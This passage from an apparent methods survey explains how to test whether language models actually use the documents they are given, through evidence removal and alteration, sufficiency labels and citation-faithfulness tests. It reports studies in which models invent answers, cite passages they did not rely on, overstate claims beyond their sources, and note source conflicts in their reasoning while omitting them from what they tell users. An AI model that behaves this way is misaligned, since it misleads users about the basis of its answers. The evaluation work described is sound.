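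*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes all these methods with one function, Π. If x is everything the system has read and written so far, Π(x) is the part that the model sees at the next step. In a recursive system, a call solves its part of the problem in a separate input and returns only the answer to the call that started it. Applying the function twice changes nothing:

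Π(Π(x)) = Π(x)

Rereading the reduced text can't recover what the reduction removed. If a call returns "30 days" but omits that this figure applies to price increases, the main model can find the mistake only by going back to the agreement.

### What agentic and recursive reading achieved

*Recursive Language Models* compared such a system with GPT-5 alone and with other methods. Questions in BrowseComp-Plus require combining information from several of 1,000 documents. Oolong-Pairs is a version of Oolong in which the answer depends on almost every pair of entries in the list. The table gives scores out of 100.

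| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11M tokens) | Oolong (131K) | Oolong-Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with BM25 search | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summarising | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a file-like store, no further calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Same, with one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Same, with three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

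GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input did not fit in its window. The Oolong texts did fit, so the gains there came from how the system used the text. BM25 did not help on Oolong, as expected when nearly every line is evidence. Without further model calls, the recursive system did worse on Oolong than GPT-5 alone, apparently because a program can search for keywords but can't judge what each line means.

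The samples are small, with 50 questions for Oolong and 20 for Oolong-Pairs, so the 12-point gain on Oolong amounts to six questions. The summarising method was also at a disadvantage because the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote its summaries.

More levels of calls do not always help. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the Oolong score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. The model often wrote faulty code, and the extra level multiplied the errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reported redundant calls, broken output formats and sharply higher token use.

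Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, ran a simpler test with newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions from seven benchmarks, once with the whole input and once with the text in files. They searched the files with ordinary commands and read them with a tool that displayed at most 8,000 characters at a time. Using files instead of the whole input changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus and by +1.0 to +30.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

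Some of the inputs were larger than Opus's 200,000-token window, so part of its gain may come from text that could not fit in one call. Four of the seven benchmarks consist of short facts hidden in long texts, which suits keyword search. But the other three use real documents, such as financial reports and legal cases, and selective reading did about as well as reading the full input, or better, on those too.

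The agents in this test rarely had to summarise their own history. On a different benchmark, where agents combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, Belcak and colleagues made them summarise their history whenever it grew too long. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.7 points across all four length limits and both models. Smaller models can lose far more. On a programming benchmark, Qwen 3 Coder Next dropped from 53.0% to 3.6% at the tightest limit, mostly because its long-winded steps left little room for progress between summaries.

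Belcak and colleagues also point out that some information cannot survive repeated summarising. For example, an agent that tosses a coin many times and keeps a summary of fixed length must eventually lose some of the results. They suggest saving the full history in a file that the agent can search, so that it can still find facts missing from the summary.

Agents do worse when they first have to find the right document. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the file-searching agent scored 77.4 on the smallest collection but 30.7 on the largest, where BM25 scored 50.5. The agent used up its budget of 80 model calls on 31% of the questions about the largest collection, but its accuracy also fell on the rest.

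### Claims about models and claims about systems

The 91% score on inputs of up to 11 million tokens measures a system that used GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini handling the further calls. Such a system includes the splitting, the search, the instructions, the tools and sometimes several models. A claim about a model concerns how well it answers from a given text, so attributing the 91% to GPT-5 would be misleading, since GPT-5 alone scored zero.

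The system around the model can matter a great deal. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini in several ways on questions about whole novels. Codex and Pi are harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions.

| System around GPT-5.4-mini | English, multiple choice | English, open | Chinese, open |
|---|---|---|---|
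| Codex, plain text file | 89.4 | 74.1 | 86.5 |
| Pi, plain text file | 88.5 | 71.6 | 68.6 |
| Pi, one index of described chunks | 91.3 | 72.6 | 70.1 |
| Pi, all chunk descriptions always in the input | 64.0 | 51.2 | 65.1 |
| Retrieval | 76.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

The model's score on the multiple-choice questions varied by 27 points depending on the system around it, or harness. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) found a similar dependence in *Is Grep All You Need?*, using 116 questions about past conversations. Keyword search was generally more accurate than embedding search, but scores varied strongly between harnesses on the same data.

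A high score doesn't show that the agent read the novel, either. Codex mostly searched for the names in the question and read only the matching passages. It sometimes recognised a famous book even though the characters had new names. When He and colleagues gave it 20 books, it still answered some multiple-choice questions correctly after a few tool calls. On the English open questions, where remembering the book helps less, its score fell from 65.7 with 5 books to 25.7 with 20.

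An evaluator can separate the model's contribution from the search's by changing only the input and keeping the model, questions and grader fixed. Suppose a set of contract questions gives these results.

| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 10% |
| Ideal passages, chosen by hand | 90% |
| Retrieved passages | 63% |
| The full contract | 76% |

The score with ideal passages comes closest to measuring the model itself. It is 10 points short of perfect, and better search could not recover those points. The 27-point drop from ideal to retrieved passages is due to the search. If the search found all the evidence for 70% of the questions, and the model used that evidence as well as it used the ideal passages, it would score 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 66%. Missing evidence therefore accounts for about 24 of the 27 points, and irrelevant chunks probably account for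 most of the other three. This assumes that the questions with all their evidence found are about as hard as the rest.

The full contract contains all the evidence, so the 14-point gap between its score and the score with the ideal passages reflects the effects of length, position and distracting text. For now, the developer should give the model the full contract. But if a better search raised coverage to 90%, with the same accuracy as before on covered and uncovered questions, retrieval would score about 78%, which is higher than the full contract's score.

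Only the first three rows are possible for contracts that do not fit in the window. A score on the shorter contracts can't replace the fourth row, because those contracts may be easier. With an agent, the text shown to the model can also differ from run to run.

Comparing two models inside the same system can favor one of them. The instructions in *Recursive Language Models* worked for GPT-5, but Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning. An evaluator who kept the instructions identical for fairness would have partly measured how well they suited each model. Giving both models the same ideal passages avoids most of this problem.

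## Testing whether an answer depends on the evidence shown

A model may guess or answer from memory even when its input contains the ideal passages. Removing or changing the evidence and asking again shows whether the answer depends on it.

### The input record

These tests work only if the evaluator knows exactly what text the model received. If a system cuts off the supply agreement before Schedule 6, for example, changing the notice period in that schedule has no effect on the answer. An evaluator who doesn't know about the cut may then conclude that the model ignores schedules.

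A grader therefore needs a record of every call. For the notice question, it might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | the exact text sent, after all cutting and retrieval |
| Tokens | 135,000 sent, 135,000 processed |
| Clause 14 | token 66,000 of the agreement, in the input |
| Schedule 6 | token 198,000 of the agreement, not in the input |
| Model | exact version and settings |
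| Output | the full answer and the reason it stopped |

Storing the text is safer than storing the settings that produced it, because the same settings can produce different text after a search index is rebuilt or a server default changes. Arjmandi recorded the provider's token counts, the exact model version, the version of his code and the temperature, a setting that controls how much answers vary at random. He requested a temperature of zero, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not accept it and ran at their default. Without the record, readers would have assumed that all four models ran at the same temperature.

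A model's answer can vary randomly even when the input doesn't change. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, and it switched between right and wrong on 3% of a set of control questions. An evaluator should therefore run the unchanged input twice and give weight only to effects clearly larger than the difference between the two runs.

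### Five conditions for the same question

The evaluator then asks each question under five conditions.

| Condition | Input for the notice question |
|---|---|
| No document | the question alone |
| Evidence only | clause 14 and Schedule 6 |
| Full shown text | everything the system normally passes to the model |
| Evidence removed | the full shown text without Schedule 6 |
| Evidence altered | the full shown text, with 90 days changed to 75 in Schedule 6 |

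As in the previous section, the first three conditions show how much the input improves accuracy over memory and guesswork, and how much the text around the evidence lowers it. Removing the evidence shows whether the model needs it to answer correctly, and altering it shows whether the model takes the answer from it.

The new figure should not appear anywhere else in the document. If the evaluator changed the notice period in the schedule to 30 days, and clause 9 also gave 30 days for price increases, a model that took its answer from clause 9 would seem to have used the schedule.

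Removing a passage also shortens the input and moves everything after it. The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the passage with an irrelevant clause of the same length. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does something similar with search results, giving the model five passages in every version of a question, whether they are helpful, poor, missing the answer or misleading.

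The table shows how to read the results for one question. It assumes that the model would give the same answers if asked again.

| Evidence in input? | No document | Evidence only | Full shown text | Evidence removed | Evidence altered | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | wrong | right | wrong | – | – | never shown |
| yes | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | new fact ignored | shown but unused |
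| yes | right | right | right | right | old answer | known beforehand |
| yes | right | right | right | right | new answer | known beforehand, but used |
| yes | wrong | right | right | wrong | new answer | used |
| yes | wrong | right | right | right | old answer | a copy or clue remains in the text |
| yes | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | new fact ignored | question too hard, or evidence incomplete |

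"Never shown" and "shown but unused" give the same results under the first three conditions, so distinguishing them requires checking the input record. A model can also produce any of these patterns by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions, so the diagnosis is more reliable for a group of questions than for a single question.

### Drop on removal and follow rate

Two numbers summarise the results for a set of questions:

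drop on removal = accuracy with the full shown text − accuracy with the evidence removed

follow rate = answers that change to match the altered fact / answers that were correct before the change

Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions about published contracts, and a model scores as follows.

| Condition | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 40 | 20% |
| Evidence only | 170 | 85% |
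| Full shown text | 150 | 75% |
| Evidence removed | 50 | 25% |

The drop on removal is 50 points. To judge whether that is a lot, the evaluator can compare it with the 55 points that the full shown text adds to the no-document baseline. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use two ratios of this kind:

share lost = (full − removed) / (full − no document) = 50 / 55 = 91%

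share recovered = (evidence only − no document) / (full − no document) = 65 / 55 = 118%

The marked passages are necessary for nearly all of the benefit and sufficient to produce it. The second ratio exceeds 100% because the rest of the contract distracts the model. If the passages alone recovered the whole benefit but removing them lost little of it, the same information would probably be elsewhere in the text.

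The evaluator now takes the 150 questions that the model answered correctly from the full shown text and changes the decisive figure in each contract. The model gives the new figure in 120 cases, the old figure in 20, and some other answer in 10. The follow rate is 120/150, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 86%.

The 20 unchanged answers may come from memory, or from a copy of the figure that the evaluator missed. The 10 other answers also changed, so they may depend on the evidence too, but they could be refusals, answers that mention both figures, or random errors. Leaving those 10 out would make the follow rate 120/140, or 86%. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate the rate with or without them.

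Removing the evidence and altering it can give different results when the model already knows the fact. Suppose the model could have answered 36 of the 150 questions without any document. Only 20 answers kept the old figure after the alteration, so the contract influenced at least 16 of the 36. But if the evaluator had removed the evidence instead, the model could have answered all 36 from memory, and the evaluator would have seen no sign that it used the contract for any of them.

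Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found the same pattern when they changed a number, often a year, in Wikipedia passages and asked the question again. In 220 cases, the small model Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. They argue that removing evidence is a weak test because it takes away support for every answer at once, while altering a figure forces the model to choose between answers.

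### What a follow rate depends on

Abbas and colleagues found that, across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. They left out about a fifth of cases because the answer matched neither number. The share from memory also depended on how far they moved the dates.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|
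| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Models are more likely to reject an implausible figure, so a follow rate means little without a description of the edits. For example, changing a notice period to 75 days is a better test than changing it to 9,000 days.

Some models detect the edit. In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the altered number but also included the memorized one and a comment that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as following the passage. If they were excluded, the share of answers from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20% (56 of 280).

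Larger models may be more likely to keep their own answer when a document contradicts it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which compares five models, GPT and Claude did so most often. Every model was more likely to keep its answer if it told the user about the conflict. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. A grader who reads only the final figure would miss this, so answers that object to the source need their own category.

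A high follow rate is not always good. An analyst who asks what a filing states wants the figure in the filing, even if it has been altered, but someone who asks what is true may want a warning. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* counts an answer taken from an altered passage as a failure, because its models are supposed to decline when the passage is misleading. The evaluator has to tell the model whether to report what the passage says or to warn or decline when it is misleading.

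### Judging whether the shown text is sufficient

Marking the evidence for every question takes a lot of work. Judging only whether the shown text as a whole is sufficient is quicker. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a text that gives a wrong answer can still be sufficient. A text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The first 200 pages of the supply agreement are insufficient for the notice question because clause 14 refers to a missing schedule.

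Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand and tested whether software could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of them, while checking whether the text contained the right answer matched 81%. That check would probably do worse on contracts, where a number like 90 may appear in many unrelated places.

They then used Gemini to sort questions from three datasets by whether the text was sufficient to answer them. The text was insufficient for 55% of the questions in MuSiQue, one of the three datasets. The larger models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient.

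Labelling errors can explain only a little of this. The published accuracy figures imply that Gemini wrongly labelled about 4 of every 53 "insufficient" texts. Joren and colleagues think that memory is the main reason, but they list several others. A guess at a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, and sometimes the text contains one step of the reasoning and the model supplies the rest. A right answer from insufficient text therefore doesn't prove that the model had memorised it.

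For part of their work, they used a smaller model that read 1,600 tokens at a time and counted the whole text as sufficient if any one piece was. This method would fail on the supply agreement, because neither clause 14 nor Schedule 6 is sufficient alone. For long documents, the labelling model has to see all of the shown text at once.

The evaluator also can't tell from the label whether the model used the text. The label separates "never shown" from the other diagnoses, but the evaluator still has to remove or alter the evidence to tell the others apart.

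### Finding the evidence by systematic removal

If nobody has marked the evidence, an evaluator can start from an answer and search for the passages that led to it. Removing one sentence at a time would take 98 extra runs for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, got useful results for such a text with 32 runs:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, on average half, and calculate how probable the model's original answer is with the rest. Repeat this with other random selections.
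3. Convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear formula better.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the sentences' scores.

The method can work with so few runs because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on two small open models. The sentences it ranked highest were generally at least as important to the answer as those chosen by the other methods they tried. However, the method needs the probability of each token, which, according to Abbas and colleagues, the developers of the leading closed models don't provide.

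Adding up weights also hides how passages work together. Suppose an answer has log-odds of 4 (a probability of 98%) when the model has the passages it needs, and −4 (2%) when it doesn't.

| Passages present | If both are needed | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A only | −4 | 4 |
| B only | −4 | 4 |
| Neither | −4 | −4 |
| Resulting score for each passage | 4 | 4 |

The log-odds are on average 4 higher when passage A is present than when it is absent in both columns, so A gets the same score in each, and so does B. From the scores alone, the evaluator can't tell whether the model needed both clause 14 and Schedule 6 or whether the contract stated the same deadline twice. The evaluator can find out by removing each passage alone and then both together.

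A passage that supports the answer may also score near zero because the model remembers the answer and would have given it without the passage. Trinh and colleagues used four such scoring methods to rank passages before and after training a model on related material. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers taken from the passages. ContextCite is therefore better suited to finding passages worth altering than to proving that the model used them.

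### Documents generated from invented facts

An evaluator can reduce the role of memory by dropping every question that the model can answer without a document, but this may leave few questions. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) kept a question only if it was about a fact newer than the model's training data and the model got it wrong without a document. On average, 23.8% of questions remained.

Alternatively, the evaluator can invent the facts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) does this with a method called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, then uses templates to turn these records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people and properties appear in several documents, as they would in a real company's files. The database also provides the answer key, so nobody has to read the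 documents to write it, and the grading needs no judge model.

Roig tested 33 models. None could have memorised the answers, so a correct answer must come from the documents or from a guess. If the documents leak into training data, he can generate new ones. The scores of two leading models varied by only 1.5 points across four separately generated collections.

But the documents are more regular than real ones, and Roig treats success on them as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. Tests that use invented facts also can't show what a model does when a document contradicts something it learned in training.

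In a smaller version of this method, *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) takes a passage from a real document and makes two copies that differ only in the invented value given for one fact. If the model answers with the value in whichever copy it was shown, its answer depends on that fact, and it could not have recalled either value from memory.

### Questions whose answer was left out

About a tenth of the questions in RIKER's main test have no answer in the documents. Some are about a plausible person or company that appears nowhere in them, and others are about an optional detail missing from a particular document, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The model should reply that the information is unknown or not applicable, and any specific answer about a company that doesn't exist must be invented.

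The table shows results from a larger test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, using a collection of about 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Facts found correctly | Answers invented when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 45.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 found facts almost as well as GLM-4.5 but invented answers eight times as often. Evaluators need unanswerable questions to detect most of this difference, but they also need answerable ones, because a model that always refuses would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions alone.

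Models also invent answers more often when the input is longer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models and found that the best invented answers to only 1.19% of such questions at 32,000 tokens. Only 11 of the models could take 200,000 tokens, and at that length all 11 exceeded 10%. GLM-4.5, one of the best at shorter lengths, was not among them.

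The text left after removing the evidence affects how often models refuse to answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) removes the supporting passage and everything else on its topic, then gives the model ten other passages. The model correctly refused 95% of the time when these passages were random, but 74–77% of the time when they were picked by three search programs for their resemblance to the question. Testing with random filler therefore makes a model look more careful than it would be with a real contract, where related text remains. For example, removing Schedule 6 still leaves clause 9, which suggests 30 days.

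Sometimes a model can reasonably answer even though a passage is missing. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes one example needed to solve a puzzle about an unfamiliar language. Three leading models were told to decline to answer when information was missing, but they almost never did, and their scores fell only slightly. They may have guessed or known something about the language. Before marking an answer as invented, the evaluator should check that the remaining text is insufficient.

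### Evidence stated twice

Long documents often state the same fact more than once. An annual report may give the same profit figure in the summary, a chart and the accounts, so removing one copy still leaves the answer in the document. Yuan and colleagues checked questions from an existing benchmark of long PDFs and found that for 19.5% of them, a required fact was also stated in full outside the passage marked as evidence. The share was 54% for questions on financial reports, but there were only 26 of these.

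They then took questions that models had answered correctly and covered the evidence with grey boxes, or masked it in the plain text. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Model | Marked evidence covered | Every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

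An evaluator who covered only the marked evidence would conclude that GPT-6.1 Sol hardly depended on the document. There are only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the difference is large for all four models. Some answers stayed correct even with every known copy covered, partly because the figure was still visible in a picture or logo.

The solution is to remove or alter every copy, but finding them is difficult. Searching for the figure finds most copies but also many unrelated passages, since "41%" can mean different things on different pages. Yuan and colleagues had a model check each candidate, which made the search more precise, but it missed nearly half the pages with copies. Even so, compared with covering only the marked evidence, also covering the copies it found had 78% of the effect of also covering all the known ones.

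If removing every copy changes the answer, the answer depends on the fact, but this doesn't show which copy the model read. An evaluator could put a different figure in each copy and see which one the model reports, though the document would then contradict itself. The attribution method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives a passage credit only for what the rest of the text can't supply. This highlights unique evidence, but a fact stated twice gets little credit even if the answer depends on it entirely.

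### Edits that create contradictions

Changing a figure in one place can make the document contradict itself. If Schedule 6 gives 75 days but a summary on page 2 still gives 90, a model that answers "90" may have taken the figure from the summary. In their first attempt, Abbas and colleagues changed numbers in the passages but not in the titles, so a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could describe the games of 2029. Correcting these mismatches roughly halved the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

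Contradictions also make questions harder. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 87% of the time on one set of questions when its sources agreed. When they conflicted, its accuracy fell to 32% or 52%, depending on the type of conflict. A careless edit that introduces a contradiction can therefore lower the follow rate even if the model reads everything.

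One remedy is to write down the rules a document must obey before changing it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 Wikipedia introductions, replacing names, dates and numbers. If a text lists 9 injured and 5 dead among 14 casualties, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and lifespans must be plausible. A program then searched for values that satisfied all the rules. Preparing the texts and their questions took about two hours per document, even with an AI model writing the first draft.

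A cheaper check is to give the edited document to a second model and see whether it finds the new answer. *Where's Waldo?* uses one model to make its edits and another to check them. Finding the new answer shows that the text supports it. The checker may still overlook an old figure elsewhere in the document, so the evaluator should search for that separately.

### Answers that combine memory and text

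Some questions depend on both the document and outside knowledge. "Is the buyer's notice period longer than the law requires?" depends on the 90 days in Schedule 6 and on a legal minimum that the contract may not state. If the minimum is 60 days, changing the schedule to 75 days would leave the right answer at "yes", so the test would not show whether the model used the schedule. The evaluator has to change it to something like 45 days, which makes the right answer "no".

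To test whether the answer also depends on the legal rule, the evaluator can add the rule to the input and then alter it as well. If the model does much better with the rule than without it, its errors came from not knowing the rule, not from misreading the contract.

Memory can also help without supplying the answer. Tighidet and colleagues asked nine models the same questions about real texts and about versions with invented names and numbers. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine did significantly worse on the invented versions. The largest drop on any question type was 15.7 points. But the wrong answers rarely matched the real-world facts, so the models were not just repeating memorized facts. Familiar subjects seem to make reasoning easier. Scores on famous companies' reports may therefore overstate how well a model handles reports from unknown companies,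 and scores on invented documents may understate how well it handles reports from famous ones.

### Questions about absence

If the correct answer to "Does the agreement limit the supplier's liability?" is no, that answer depends on every page, so there is no evidence passage to remove. The evaluator can instead insert a clause that limits liability and see whether the model's answer changes to "yes". The follow rate is then the share of correct "no" answers that change to "yes". A model that always answers "no" would get the original question right but have a follow rate of zero. Inserting the clause in different places also shows whether the model checks the whole document.

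If a model is asked whether a document contains a particular clause, and the system has cut the document, even a correct "no" has no basis, because the clause might be in the missing part. The best answer is that the pages provided contain no such clause, but a grader can recognise this as the best answer only with a record of what the model was given.

Asking a model what is missing can't replace a record of what it was shown. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gives models a text and a copy with some lines deleted, then has them identify the missing lines. Models did poorly, and did worse when fewer lines were missing. In normal use, they don't have the original for comparison.

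### Totals and summaries

A total also depends on the whole document, but the effect of a change is easy to calculate. If the evaluator changes one subsidiary's profit to a loss everywhere it appears in the report, the number of loss-making subsidiaries should rise by one. Repeating this with subsidiaries in different parts of the report shows which parts the model includes in its count.

Summaries are harder to test because many different ones can be correct. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only question answering and that a text may or may not be sufficient for a summary. Removing one page may barely change the summary even if the model read that page carefully.

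Individual statements are easier to test than the whole summary. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied their method to summaries of news articles, each statement usually depended on only a few sentences in the article. An evaluator can alter those sentences and check whether the statement changes. For an annual report, the evaluator might change 40 figures spread evenly over the pages and ask for a new summary. If the summary mentions 12 of them and gives the new value for 11, the follow rate is 11/12, or 92%.

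The other 28 figures need a different test, because the model may have read them and left them out as unimportant. The evaluator can list in advance the facts that any good summary must include, such as a warning that the company may run out of money, and insert one of them on a different page in each test. If the warning appears in the summary when it is on page 5 but not when it is on page 150, its position in the report affects whether the model uses it.

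## Citations, and graders that read only part of the document

Altering the evidence and asking again takes extra runs for every question. Most users instead check an answer by its citations, which link each statement to a clause, page or web address. A citation can have three properties: the cited passage exists, it supports the statement, and the model relied on it.

Suppose a model answers the notice question with "90 days" and cites Schedule 6 of the supply agreement. A reader can look up the schedule to check that it exists and supports the answer, but this doesn't show that the model relied on it. If the model received only the first 200 pages, it could have found in clause 14 that Schedule 6 sets the notice period, guessed 90 days, and cited the schedule without having its text.

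### What citation precision and recall measure

The usual citation scores come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The model gets a question and several 100-word passages, and has to cite passages for each sentence of its answer. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then checks the citations:

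citation recall = sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support / all sentences

citation precision = citations that pass / all citations

A citation passes if the cited passages together fully support its sentence and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages still support the sentence without it.

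For example, a model might write that the buyer can end the agreement without cause on 90 days' notice, and cite clause 14, Schedule 6 and clause 9. Together the three citations support the sentence, so recall is 1. Clause 9 is about price increases and adds no support, so precision is 2/3. If the model had cited only clause 14, both scores would be zero, even though that clause is part of the evidence.

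The automatic checks agreed with human annotators on 85% of recall judgements and 78% of precision judgements. The checking model does not detect partial support, which explains part of the difference in precision.

Neither formula measures how the model arrived at its answer. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT answered questions from memory, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The model could not have relied on these passages, but the citations still scored 26.7% on both recall and precision. When ChatGPT read five passages and cited them itself, it scored 73.6% on recall and 72.5% on precision. A better search program could raise the 26.7% scores without the model reading anything.

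Researchers still use these measures. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports 83.4% precision and 73.5% recall for a trained agent on the same set of questions. These figures measure how often the citations support the answer, which helps readers who want to check it, but they do not measure how often the agent used the passages.

### Testing whether the model relied on a citation

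Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model received the cited passage and the passage both supports the statement and causally affected it. They suspected that models often post-rationalize, meaning that they answer from memory and then look for a matching passage.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations, on questions from Google users. The model answered each question using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave the model no good reason to cite that passage, and the table shows how often it did so anyway.

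| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure is how often a test designed to induce unfaithful citations succeeded. It doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations point to passages the model didn't use. The test also can't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read it in the right passage and then chosen the citation by matching words. In either case, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

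*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the input.

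When they added the words to a passage the model had not cited, the citation moved there for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web pages. These rates can't be compared directly with the 57%, because the model, prompt and scoring were different. The wide range suggests that a rate measured on one kind of document may not hold for another.

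The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Without the added phrase, the model cited these passages in 100% of cases, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected only passages it cited. The 79–90% rate with the phrase therefore doesn't show that the phrase caused the citations. When they counted only citations attached to the statement in question, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% is harder to interpret than their 57%.

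Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their results, which is that once the words are in a passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current commercial models.

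Asking a model what it used cannot replace a test. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) asked models whether an answer came from a document or from their own knowledge. Their reports often changed when the question was replaced, but not when the document was replaced and the answer stayed the same.

Citations may also omit text that influenced the answer. In a worked example from *ProvenAI* (2026), the citations matched the annotated evidence perfectly, but removing any of seven uncited sources changed the answer or its citations, while one cited source had little influence. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) also found that when agents search a network of linked entries, removing entries that an agent had visited but not cited lowered its accuracy.

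*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a source as influential only if removing it changes the answer. This definition has the same weakness as the removal tests in the previous section, because a source that only confirms what the model already knew is not counted as influential.

### Citations to text the model never received

A citation to text outside the model's input can still be useful, because it tells the reader where to check the statement, and the passage may support it. But the model must have got the information elsewhere, perhaps from a search preview, another document, or its training data.

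Such citations seem to be common in research reports written by AI agents. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked which cited pages the agents had opened. Across 65 reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of 496 cited pages, or 19%. For the rest, it worked from search previews, typically about 585 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 fetched only 2% of its cited pages in full, but Anthropic encrypts the search results, so Sonnet may have received much more of the text than this suggests.

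A log of opened pages can also overstate what a model read. On the same questions, the research agent QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited, but a separate model read those pages and passed on only extracts and a short summary.

Singha Roy and colleagues also measured how often the reports drew conclusions stronger than the cited pages justified. They gave both models the full text of those pages and had them write the reports again, with and without an instruction to keep conclusions within the evidence. The table shows the share of claims that a judge model rated as materially overstated.

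| Input | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full pages and instruction | 12% | 25% |

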